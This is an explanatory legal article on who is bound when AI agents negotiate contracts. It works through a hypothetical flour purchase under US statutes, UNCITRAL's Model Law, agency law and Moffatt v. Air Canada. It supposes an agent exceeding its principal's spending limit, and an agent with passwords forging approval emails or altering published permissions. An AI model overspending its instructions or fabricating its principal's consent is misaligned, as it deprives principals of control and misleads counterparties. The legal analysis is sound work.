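# Whose meaning binds when AI agents make deals with other AI agents

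## Two AI agents, two principals and one agreement

In commerce, an AI agent is software built on a language model that looks for goods, compares offers, bargains, orders and pays on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Calling the software an agent doesn't settle whether the law regards it as one. When the buyer and the seller both use such software, the two programs can reach a deal that neither principal has read, each working from instructions that the other side can't see. If the principals turn out to have wanted different things, someone has to decide what they agreed to.

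Suppose Ana, who owns bakeries, tells her AI agent to buy "20 tons" of flour and spend no more than $15,000. Her agent negotiates with a mill's AI agent, and they agree on 20 tons at $800 a ton, or $16,000 in all. Ana meant metric tonnes of 1,000 kg and expects 20,000 kg of flour, but the mill's owner meant American short tons of 2,000 pounds and loads about 18,144 kg. The difference is about 1,856 kg, worth about $1,485 at 80 cents a kilogram, the price as Ana understood it.

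Both readings fit every word the agents exchanged. If the mill's reading binds, Ana pays about $882 for each metric tonne when she thought she was paying $800. If hers binds, the mill gets about $726 for each short ton when its owner expected $800, so the owner can complain just as sincerely.

When the truck arrives this will look like one quarrel over one delivery, but it holds four questions:

- Is the deal Ana's act at all? She wrote none of the messages and read none of them before the agents agreed.
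- Did her private limit matter? She said $15,000, her agent agreed to $16,000, and the mill had no way of knowing about the difference.
- What does "ton" mean in this agreement, given that each principal had a definite unit in mind and the units differ?
- What if the mill's side knew she was mistaken? Perhaps Ana's agent had mentioned that her bakeries weigh everything in kilograms, and the mill's agent drew the right conclusion and kept going.

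These issues can arise separately. If the agents had settled at $740 a ton, the total would have been $14,800, which is within the limit, but the problem over tons would remain. If both principals had meant short tons, the amount of flour would be right, but Ana's agent would still have overspent by $1,000. What the mill knew could also change the outcome, even if the wording of the agreement stayed the same. Whether the deal is Ana's act has to be settled first, because if it isn't, she can't be held to it.

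Arbitrators already expect disputes roughly like this. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published in April 2026, asks what happens when nobody can say clearly what deal an agent made, who authorised it, or which terms and which country's law govern it. The article introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack, the association's president, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply existing doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous software, and predict costly and uneven results.

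### Reading a principal and dealing with a stranger

Ana's wishes matter in two relations, and they don't matter in the same way in both.

What Ana privately meant is the natural guide for her own agent, because the agent works for her. If she writes "20 tons" and all her recipes and past orders are in kilograms, a good agent takes her to mean tonnes rather than holding her to a dictionary definition she never had in mind. If it is unsure, it can ask her, which takes a minute.

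Agents still do this job unevenly. In the autumn of 2026, Visa sent 22 personal AI agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or never asked an important question, such as whether the television was good for games.

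Ana's private intent can't play the same part between her agent and the mill's, because the mill has no access to it. Stern and Greenwood note in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a guide to the American law on agents that buy things, that outsiders may not know what the user told the agent and rely on what they see from it. The mill sees "20 tons at $800", but not Ana's recipes, her limit or the conversation in which she set the task.

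Two agents can misunderstand each other even when each reads its own principal perfectly. Suppose that in the flour deal, Ana's agent knows she means tonnes and the mill's agent knows its owner means short tons. They exchange the same words as before, each interprets them as its own principal would, and each reports a success. Perfect reading may even make the mistake harder to catch, since an agent that is certain of its principal's unit has less reason to ask about anyone else's. Running both agents on the same model wouldn't fix this either, because each principal's instructions go only to its own agent.

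A careful agent would have written "20,000 kg", an easy fix that agents should use. But it requires foreseeing how a stranger will understand a message, and an agent can know Ana's business thoroughly and still be poor at that. However good agents become, some messages will still be ambiguous. Someone must then bear the $1,485, and even a perfect record of what each principal privately meant doesn't settle who, because each honestly meant something different.

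The two sides also cannot simply show each other their instructions. Ana has good reason to keep her $15,000 ceiling private, because a mill that knows it has little reason to offer a lower price, but she has no reason to hide her unit. A principal's instructions usually include both information that is harmless to share and information that loses its value once the other side sees it. The agent has to separate the two before it writes anything to the other side.

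*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) conflates the two relations in a holiday example. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family trip. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent that drops the checked bags. Wagman treats these as one kind of failure, in which the user authorised the payments and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is nothing like what the user asked for. That describes the trip as a whole, but the mistakes differ. The wrong weekend is between the user and the user's agent, because the airline only sold tickets for the date ordered. The bags involve the airline much more, because its agent proposed the change and the user's agent accepted it. What the user's agent agreed to depends on the messages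 the two agents exchanged, and a better understanding of what the user wanted won't settle it afterwards.

### What agents buy and sell, 2024 to 2026

The airline's and the mill's agents are hypothetical. Most AI agents that spend money in late 2026 simply buy from shops with posted prices.

Consumers have been able to buy goods inside an AI product since November 2024, when the AI search company Perplexity began letting paying users in the United States order without leaving its site. In September 2025 OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT, beginning with sellers on Etsy (Fortune, 2025), but shelved it early in 2026. Amazon's "Buy For Me" passes a customer's payment and address details to an outside merchant. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, which surveys these products, describes agents for separate parties dealing with each other as only "edging closer to reality".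 In these products, the seller set the price and the software either accepted or declined it.

Meta claims more for Muse, which it launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, quotes the company as saying that Muse can open a browser and fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf". So far, its buying looks like ordinary shopping. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that Muse placed 53% of the orders from AI agents in the last week of November at merchants that use Forter's fraud screening. Muse adds goods to the cart and fills in the forms on the shop's own web pages, as a person would. Orders from ChatGPT and Google mostly go through a commerce protocol instead, a standard interface through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout.

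Within weeks of Muse's arrival, the shops' own pages became the main route for agent orders on Forter's network. Their share rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Neither route needs an AI on the seller's side. A buyer's agent can still misread a listing that offers flour by the ton, but the shop wrote that listing for everyone, and nobody there replies to the agent, so the shop has no chance to notice that this buyer has the wrong unit in mind.

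Shopping by AI agents is growing fast from a very small base. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving shopping days as in the 2025 peak season, a multiple that implies a tiny starting number. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle a transaction for them.

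Payment systems are starting to support purchases by AI agents. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay Visa merchants, though The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that they gave no launch date or price. The product, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says it lets agents pay through businesses' existing systems without access to the user's card details, and that it is available at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Constantin (2026) describes the purchase process in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment, and the approval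 leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

If Ana had bought her flour this way, she would have seen the $16,000 total on the screen and could have stopped the order. She would also have seen "20 tons", which would have looked right to her, so this kind of human check works well for catching an order over the limit but can't catch a misunderstanding about the unit. Even the check on the total may not last, because OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

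Many sellers would rather not deal with agents. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines announced two days before Wallet's launch that it would block them from booking tickets. Wagman's haggling airline therefore seems unlikely to appear soon.

Sellers also use AI, usually to deal with people. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI began letting eligible American online businesses set up a Business Agent, which chats with customers inside ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, reports that customers who want to buy go on to the firm's own website, so a person talks to an AI and then uses an ordinary online shop. As in the flour deal, though, the customer sees the agent's answers but not the guidelines behind them. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* tells sellers that the agent answers "using guidelines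 you control".

In practice, AI bargaining has gone furthest in business purchasing, which includes Ana's order. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting supplier contracts are binding. In these deployments the buyer uses the AI, and the supplier may well be a person typing replies. Mastercard has announced agents that will procure services for businesses, including smaller firms, and the example in Fortune (2026) is a coffee shop that wants an advertising campaign for a launch.

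Customers give these agents more freedom on smaller deals and after using them for longer. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, explained this on an investor's podcast in October 2026, which 鲍 wrote up in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Keil said no customer begins with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, on deals of $10,000 or $20,000, the agent drafts a proposal in each round and a person confirms it before it goes out. As trust builds, customers let the agent negotiate alone, first over a few thousand dollars and later over tens or even hundreds of thousands. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human engineers involved throughout.

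Ana's $16,000 purchase is in the range where automated negotiation starts. Keil argues for automating these purchases because big companies never used to negotiate those below $50,000, as they lacked the staff. Even a mediocre negotiating agent therefore carries almost no risk, he says, because it does better than not negotiating. Keil is selling the product, and his argument holds only if the worst a bad negotiator can do is pay the asking price. Ana's agent overspent and left the unit open in a deal that the mill had good reason to think was closed.

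At least one commercial deal between AI agents has been announced. The agents were Russian and Indian, and the news came at the AI Journey conference in Russia in late November 2026. It was the first such cross-border deal for Russia, according to Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*. A conference announcement is weak evidence, and "concluded by two agents" can mean anything from open bargaining to two programs confirming terms that people had already set. Bargaining between AI agents is much better documented in experiments, including an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations.

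## Why an AI agent's messages count as its user's own acts

The mill can hold Ana to her agent's messages only if the law treats them as her own acts. Attribution is the legal rule that determines whose act an automated system's output is.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can enact, and in 2024 it adopted one on automated contracting. In its guide to that law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes attribution as finding the person "behind" an output, so that nobody can treat the output as the machine's own act. Attribution does not settle what a message means. The mill could prove that "20 tons at $800" came from Ana and still have to argue about which kind of ton she meant. Attribution also does not decide who pays when something goes wrong, although a court will usually have to settle whose act it was first.

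Attribution in this sense also differs from proving who sent a message. If a thief had got into Ana's account and ordered the flour, she would say the order never came from her. UNCITRAL leaves that kind of dispute to other rules, including its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which sometimes lets a recipient rely on a message sent without the apparent sender's permission. In the flour deal, everyone accepts that the messages came from the software Ana set to work, and the question is whether that software can commit her while she isn't watching.

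### The American statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template that US state legislatures can enact, dealt with much of this long before language models existed. Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, follows the original almost word for word. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with a machine under this section, for example by clicking "I agree" on a website.

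An "electronic agent" in the Act is a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to records without a person's review. The commissioners had in mind a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. The carmaker's computer sends the order when the information it receives falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms because the order falls within its own limits. No employee at either firm looks at the order. Ana's software fits the definition too, but it composed its own messages and went past the price limit she had set, which the carmaker's computer couldn't do.

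One objection is that a contract needs intention, and Ana intended nothing in particular when the two agents agreed. The commissioners addressed this in the official comment on section 14, writing that when machines make the contract, the necessary intention flows from "the programing and use of the machine". Ana's intention would therefore lie in setting up her agent and sending it out to buy. Courts can use the comment to interpret the section, though it isn't part of the statute's text.

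This worked better in 1999 than it does for Ana. The carmaker chose the rules its computer followed. Ana did not program her agent in that sense. One company trained the model, another may have built the purchasing product around it, and she typed a short instruction. The argument therefore rests mostly on her use of the agent. That use is enough to show that she meant to buy flour through it, but it is a poor basis for saying that she meant to pay $16,000, which her instruction ruled out.

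The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the Act on the assumption that an electronic agent can do only what its preset programming allows. But the commissioners thought artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise these new abilities. They didn't explain whether it should then be easier or harder to hold a user to what the agent did.

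Congress passed a matching federal rule in 2000 in the law commonly called E-SIGN. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a contract doesn't lose legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section doesn't specify when an agent's action counts as that person's own.

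The state Act is not entirely clear on this. In their introduction, the commissioners wrote that machines that people program and use will bind the user, even if no one reviewed the transaction. They also wrote that the Act leaves it to other law to decide whether a record is a particular person's. The two statements are consistent if the Act removes only the defence that no human took part and leaves the user free to raise others. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle what "ton" means.

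### How the Model Law finds the person

Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting provides the attribution rule that E-SIGN takes for granted. It begins with any procedure the parties agreed on, perhaps in a contract that governs their regular dealings or in the rules of a platform both have joined. Suppose Ana and the mill had met on a grain marketplace whose rules treat every order bearing a buyer's account key as that buyer's order. That rule would decide, between the two of them, whose order it was.

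Without such a procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

It isn't always obvious who "uses" a system. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the parties to a contract programmed or operated their own machines, or had someone do it for them. In the newer law, UNCITRAL allows for parties who rely on a third party's system and have little control over how it runs, which describes most people with an AI agent. Its guide directs courts to the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in all the circumstances. The guide lists five factors that may help, and most of them point to Ana:

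| Factor | In the flour deal |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | Ana, who set it to buy flour |
| Who controlled its operating parameters and the action | Ana chose the goods, the quantity and the price limit, but the vendor shaped how the agent behaves |
| Who benefits from the action | Ana gets the flour; the vendor gets a fee at most |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | It supplies her bakeries |
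| Trade usage and the parties' past practice | Earlier orders that she accepted and paid for would strengthen the link |

Control is the only factor that points partly to someone other than Ana. The court doesn't have to find that Ana knew about each step her agent took, or work out what she was thinking when she used it. Article 7 avoids the difficulty in the American comment because it doesn't require the court to find that anyone had an intention.

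UNCITRAL's drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind. Outcomes in contract law often depend on what a party intended or knew, which is hard to determine when a system with no mind of its own acted. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. That is close to what the American commissioners wrote in 1999. UNCITRAL omitted the rule, mainly because legal requirements and the situations in which courts apply them vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

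A court could therefore attribute the $16,000 acceptance to Ana without deciding whether she intended it. Her intention might matter later, if the contract law governing the sale requires intention or if she pleads mistake. UNCITRAL leaves complaints about unexpected results to the law of mistake and similar rules, and to an optional Article 8, which can stop the other side from relying on an action if that side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

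The words "for that purpose" may let users dispute some of their agents' deals. Ana used her agent to buy flour, and an agent that pays too much for flour is still doing that job. If it had leased a delivery van, she could argue that she wasn't using it for that purpose. She might not win, since a court could define the purpose as broadly as "buying things for the business", but she would have a stronger argument than that she didn't expect the lease.

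The Model Law has legal force only in countries that have enacted it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. A firm trading abroad can look up the other side's country in UNCITRAL's table of enactments, dated 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce by the time it adopted the new one, so its texts can spread widely. A separate Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries take up the newer texts, including the one on automated contracting, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The case for a common rule is that cross-border sellers otherwise face different rules in each country. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, sees these differences as an obstacle to using AI in trade, and finds that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't deal adequately with AI's autonomy.

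### The airline and its chatbot

A small Canadian case tested whether a company could disclaim responsibility for its own software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

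Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but wouldn't pay the difference.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

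Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. (The damages should have been C$10 higher. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the decision uses C$1,630.36.)

Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. It occurs when one party carelessly gives misleading information to someone it owes a duty of care, who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Moffatt won because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Contract came up only as a defence, which failed because the airline relied on terms in its tariff but never produced the relevant part. Rivers didn't decide whether the chatbot had made an offer or whether its answer became part of the ticket contract, so the case isn't a ruling that a chatbot's promises bind the company as contract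 terms.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so the sum was about what Rivers would have awarded if he had enforced the chatbot's answer. But Moffatt's case rested on careless information, while the mill would claim that Ana agreed to buy flour. It wouldn't need to show that she had been careless in choosing or instructing her agent. *Moffatt* therefore helps the mill only in its first step, where Rivers refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline. Even that step has limited weight, because a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

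British regulators are also working from existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, information rights and communications. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents, what the four regulators are already doing and how they will work together as use grows. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, they set out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

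The competition regulator gives businesses more specific advice in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. A business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplies the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance would matter if the mill's agent misled a household customer, but it covers a firm's duties under consumer law and doesn't settle when a buyer's own agent commits the buyer to a contract.

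### A tool or a legal agent

The statutes mostly avoid the question raised by comparing software to an employee. The instrument view, as it might be called, treats an AI agent as equipment. UNCITRAL takes this view in its guide, which describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The American commissioners likewise reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no volition of its own.

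The alternative is to apply agency law, the rules for one person acting on behalf of another. Ana's arrangement looks like delegation because she described a job in ordinary words and left the bargaining to the software, which is how she would have dealt with a human buyer, not a vending machine. But a legal agent has to be a person, so a court would need to extend agency law or borrow its rules by analogy.

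The two approaches often lead to the same result. Air Canada would probably have lost under agency law too, because companies are regularly held liable for what their human staff tell customers. The approaches lead to different results when the software exceeds its instructions.

On the instrument view, Ana's $15,000 limit is a setting on her own equipment. If the equipment accepts a price of $16,000 anyway, the acceptance is still hers, and she has to seek relief under the law of mistake or bring a claim against the vendor. Under agency law, the first question would be whether the agent had authority to agree to that price. Ana hadn't given it, so the mill would need some other basis for holding her to the deal, such as apparent authority, which depends on what Ana's own conduct led the mill reasonably to believe. Without one, Ana could walk away or ratify the deal.

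Agency law would therefore give Ana an extra defence against the mill. If she had used a human agent who claimed authority they didn't have, the mill might have been able to hold that person liable. The mill can't sue Ana's software, which has no money and no legal personality. Applying the rest of agency law without that protection would leave the mill worse off because Ana chose software over a person. That is a good reason to prefer the instrument view, at least between Ana and a seller who didn't know about her limit.

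The instrument view also has a weakness, because it is based on tools that didn't ignore clear instructions. If the carmaker's computer ordered too many parts, someone had probably set the limit wrongly, but Ana set hers correctly. Holding her responsible can still be fair, because she chose to use the agent and the mill had no say in it, but doing so assigns a risk and doesn't show what she intended. UNCITRAL's guide fairly openly treats unexpected actions as a matter of risk, starting from the position that a party using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

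The choice also affects what each side is treated as knowing. Agency law can treat what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal. If the mill's software is only a tool, a court may have to ask what the mill's owner knew or should have known, even if the software had inferred from Ana's messages that she thinks in kilograms.

A court can apply both Article 7 and agency law in one case, because UNCITRAL doesn't intend the article to displace agency law, and a person may use a system on someone else's behalf. Suppose Ana's bookkeeper had used the AI agent for her. The court could attribute the software's messages to the bookkeeper as its user, then apply ordinary agency law to decide whether the bookkeeper could bind Ana.

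### Whose act the flour deal is

In the actual deal, Ana gave the instruction herself. If American law governs the sale, under section 14 she can't escape the deal merely because she never reviewed the messages. The Act covers sales of goods and applies where the parties have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement because both sent software to negotiate. Under Article 7, the messages would be hers because she used the system to buy flour. The unexpected extra $1,000 wouldn't change that on its own.

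The mill's owner likewise can't blame the mill's software for agreeing to "20 tons" without specifying short tons, because that message was the owner's own act.

The company that supplied Ana's agent doesn't become the buyer just because its product wrote the messages. Ana may still have a claim against the company because the agent ignored her limit, and UNCITRAL doesn't affect such claims. The value of such a claim is uncertain. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. In the meantime, the mill will want its $16,000 from Ana, who told her agent, but not the mill, that she wouldn't pay more than $15,000.

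## Authority: when private limits on an agent bind the other side

Ana's $15,000 limit matters most if a court applies the rules for human agents, because under those rules an agent needs some kind of authority to commit a principal.

In the United States those rules come mostly from judges' decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, condenses the decisions into a Restatement, which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) separates actual authority, which depends on what the principal told the agent, from apparent authority, which depends on what the principal showed the outsider. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards.

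### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. The principal needn't spell everything out. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a boss wants an urgent document delivered to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and says nothing about cost. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though other carriers charge $100 and $75. That is probably within the assistant's authority, but it wouldn't be if the boss had set a $100 cap.

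Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) reprints, covers ambiguous instructions. If the agent knows what the principal meant, it can rely on that meaning. If not, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would. Ana's private meaning therefore counts in law for deciding what she allowed her own agent to do. A human buyer who knew she meant metric tonnes would have had no actual authority to order short tons.

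Apparent authority doesn't depend on that conversation. Under sections 2.03 and 3.03, the principal must indicate through words or conduct (a "manifestation") that the agent may act for it. The outsider must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to the manifestation. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority also requires a reasonable belief, but on the agent's part.

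An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says that apparent authority can never arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The instruction also requires that the outsider relied on the appearance of authority and was harmed by doing so. Section 2.03 of the Restatement doesn't require harmful reliance, which instead belongs to a separate rule, estoppel. That rule can make a person liable for carelessly letting others believe that someone was acting for them.

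A Nebraska nursing home case shows how strictly courts can apply this. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother, Manda Baker, for years, always with her permission. When she entered the home in 2005, an employee took him to an office to sign papers while she stayed in her room. One was an agreement to arbitrate all disputes, which stated that it wasn't a condition of admission. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, also in Open Casebook, the court held that he had actual authority to sign the papers the home required, but not the optional one. He had no apparent authority to sign it either, because Baker had never indicated to the home that her son could give up her right to go to court.

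Section 4.01, which the American Law Institute quotes in a case note, defines ratification as affirming another's earlier act, so that the act takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. A principal can ratify by saying so, or by conduct that justifies others in assuming she consents. Section 4.06 protects a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts, but if she realises that she lacks them and ratifies anyway, she takes the risk.

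### Three versions of the $15,000 limit

To apply these rules to Ana, a court has to treat her software as if it were a person buying on her behalf. If it does, the agent never had actual authority to pay $16,000, because no reasonable person in that role could think she wanted to pay more than the maximum she had just set.

If the mill never saw the limit, it has to rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the mill saw Ana do. Say she had opened a trade account with the mill in her bakeries' name and connected her agent to it. The mill could then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to buy flour for her on ordinary terms, and $800 a ton gave it no reason for suspicion. The deal would bind her at $16,000. If the agent had agreed to $1,600 a ton when everyone else was paying $800, the mill should have wondered whether Ana knew.

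Her private limit wouldn't help her even if the mill had thought the agent was trading for itself. Under Section 2.06, a principal the seller didn't know about can't rely on instructions that give the agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have believed it had if the seller had known about the principal.

Ana would still have a claim against a human buyer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has permission to spend $100, spends $150 and has to cover the extra $50. By the same reasoning, a human buyer would owe Ana $1,000.

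Suppose the mill's agent had seen the limit, perhaps because Ana's order form stated "maximum $15,000". The mill could then no longer reasonably believe that her agent had authority to accept $16,000, so the agent would lack apparent authority and the mill would have no deal at that price. The mill also could not hold her to $15,000, because that would buy 18.75 tons at $800 a ton, a quantity nobody had agreed on.

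It matters where the mill learned of the limit. If Ana's agent had only written "I can't go above $15,000" while bargaining, the mill might have taken it for a bluff, since buyers often say such things. When the agent then accepted $16,000, a human seller might have supposed that it had checked with Ana, but that is harder to believe if the acceptance arrived a second later. An agent's words can destroy apparent authority by making it unreasonable for the other side to believe the agent is authorized. They can't create apparent authority, though, so if the agent had added "Ana has now approved $16,000", the mill would have had only the agent's word for it and should have asked Ana.

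Showing the limit therefore protects Ana, but it also gives away the number she most wants to hide. She could instead tell the mill that no order is final until she confirms it, which reveals nothing about price. But she would then have to be available to confirm orders, which she used the agent partly to avoid.

In the third version, the agent had neither kind of authority. The flour arrives on Monday with an invoice for $16,000. Ana reads the invoice, has the flour unloaded and starts baking with it, which ratifies the purchase. She can't keep the flour and pay only $15,000, because ratification applies to the whole bargain. If she wanted to object to the price, she should have refused delivery or at least called the mill before using the flour.

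Ratification resolves the overspending, because it makes "20 tons at $800" Ana's agreement as if she had authorised it, but a court would still have to decide what "ton" meant. If she accepted the load without noticing that it weighed 18,144 kg rather than 20,000 kg, she could also argue that she lacked a material fact.

The result on Monday would be less clear if nobody had read the invoice. Bakery staff might unload the flour without knowing the price, and the AI agent might pay the bill. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by the principal. It makes little sense to treat a payment by the software that overspent as the principal's decision.

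### What a principal shows through software

In the first version, the outcome depended on Ana's trade account. Principals used to show outsiders that an agent had authority through a letter, an introduction or a job title. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1891 that a principal, simply by employing an agent, leads the public to understand that the agent has certain powers (quoted in Barnes 2021). For human agents, custom fills in what those powers are. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of an intergovernmental body's commentary on contract principles, gives the example of an apartment building manager, who can grant short leases without special permission. No comparable custom defines what an "AI purchasing agent" can do. One user's agent may only compare prices while another's signs contracts, and the two can look identical to an outsider.

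The outsider therefore has to go by more specific signs, and each supports a different inference.

A login is fairly good evidence that an agent has authority to place routine orders. By opening an account and giving her agent the password, Ana tells the mill that orders from that account are hers, but not that the agent may negotiate a five-year supply contract. Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If Ana stops using the agent but leaves it connected to the account, its next order may still bind her.

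A payment credential, such as a card number that works for $16,000, suggests that Ana let her agent spend that much. The mill gets this signal through a bank, but that needn't matter, because the court in *Koricic* accepted that a third person's statement can count if the outsider can trace it to the principal. But a working card is evidence only about money, not about whether the agent may accept an unusual delivery date or waive Ana's right to return bad flour.

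An address at the company's domain is even weaker evidence of authority. It shows that someone at the bakeries let the agent write in their name, but an intern has an address there too. An address that begins with "purchasing" is somewhat better evidence, because Ana chose a label that describes a job.

A permission that Ana publishes herself, for instance on her bakeries' website, is the clearest sign of how far her agent's authority extends. UNIDROIT's commentary recommends written authority for the same reason, since it gives the principal, the agent and the outsider evidence of the authority's scope. Ana bears the consequences if she sets the published limit too high, and the mill bears them if it ignores the limit.

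An agent with Ana's passwords can produce all of these signs itself, which was mostly not true of the older ones. It could send the mill an email from her address reading "Ana here, $16,000 is fine", or change the permission on her website. The rule against relying on an agent's own claims depends on the outsider being able to tell the agent's acts from the principal's, and here the mill can't. A court might decide that Ana made the manifestation when she handed over the passwords, or might apply estoppel on the ground that she was careless. If it did neither, the mill would be relying on a forgery by the software it was dealing with. The mill's safest course is to confirm large orders through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a phone call to Ana.

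The outsider's belief is also harder to identify when the mill uses an AI agent. Section 2.03 requires a third party who "reasonably believes" in the authority, and the mill's owner had no belief about an order they hadn't seen. A court could look to the owner's general belief that agents with customer accounts may place orders. This would work for an ordinary purchase, but it would let the mill ignore a warning that reached only its software. The court could instead ask what the software believed, but Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific problem.

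The better test is what a reasonable seller would have believed if it had received all the information that reached the mill's software. This test doesn't require anyone to examine the inside of a model. If the order data included Ana's $15,000 maximum, that limit would count against the mill even if the mill's agent never used the field, so the mill would gain nothing by using a program that skips relevant data. However, the test departs from the wording of section 2.03, which requires an actual belief as well as a reasonable one.

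### Twelve thousand purchases over a weekend

Ratification becomes harder when the agent makes more purchases than anyone can check. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* summarises a scenario from McCormack and Hoffman's paper on disputes over agents' deals. A company gives a procurement agent broad authority, and over one weekend it makes 12,000 purchases from hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts an indemnity clause that requires the company to cover certain losses suffered by the suppliers. On Monday the company takes in the goods and pays invoices as usual, without noticing the clause.

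Hoffman thinks the company has a weak case. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act ratifies it, including terms the principal never saw. The defence "I didn't know" is open to the objection that the company chose not to look.

The suppliers may not need ratification, though. If an employee ticked the wrong box in the settings, the agent did what the company told it to, and a human agent in that position would have had actual authority. Actual authority would be missing only if the software misapplied a correct setting.

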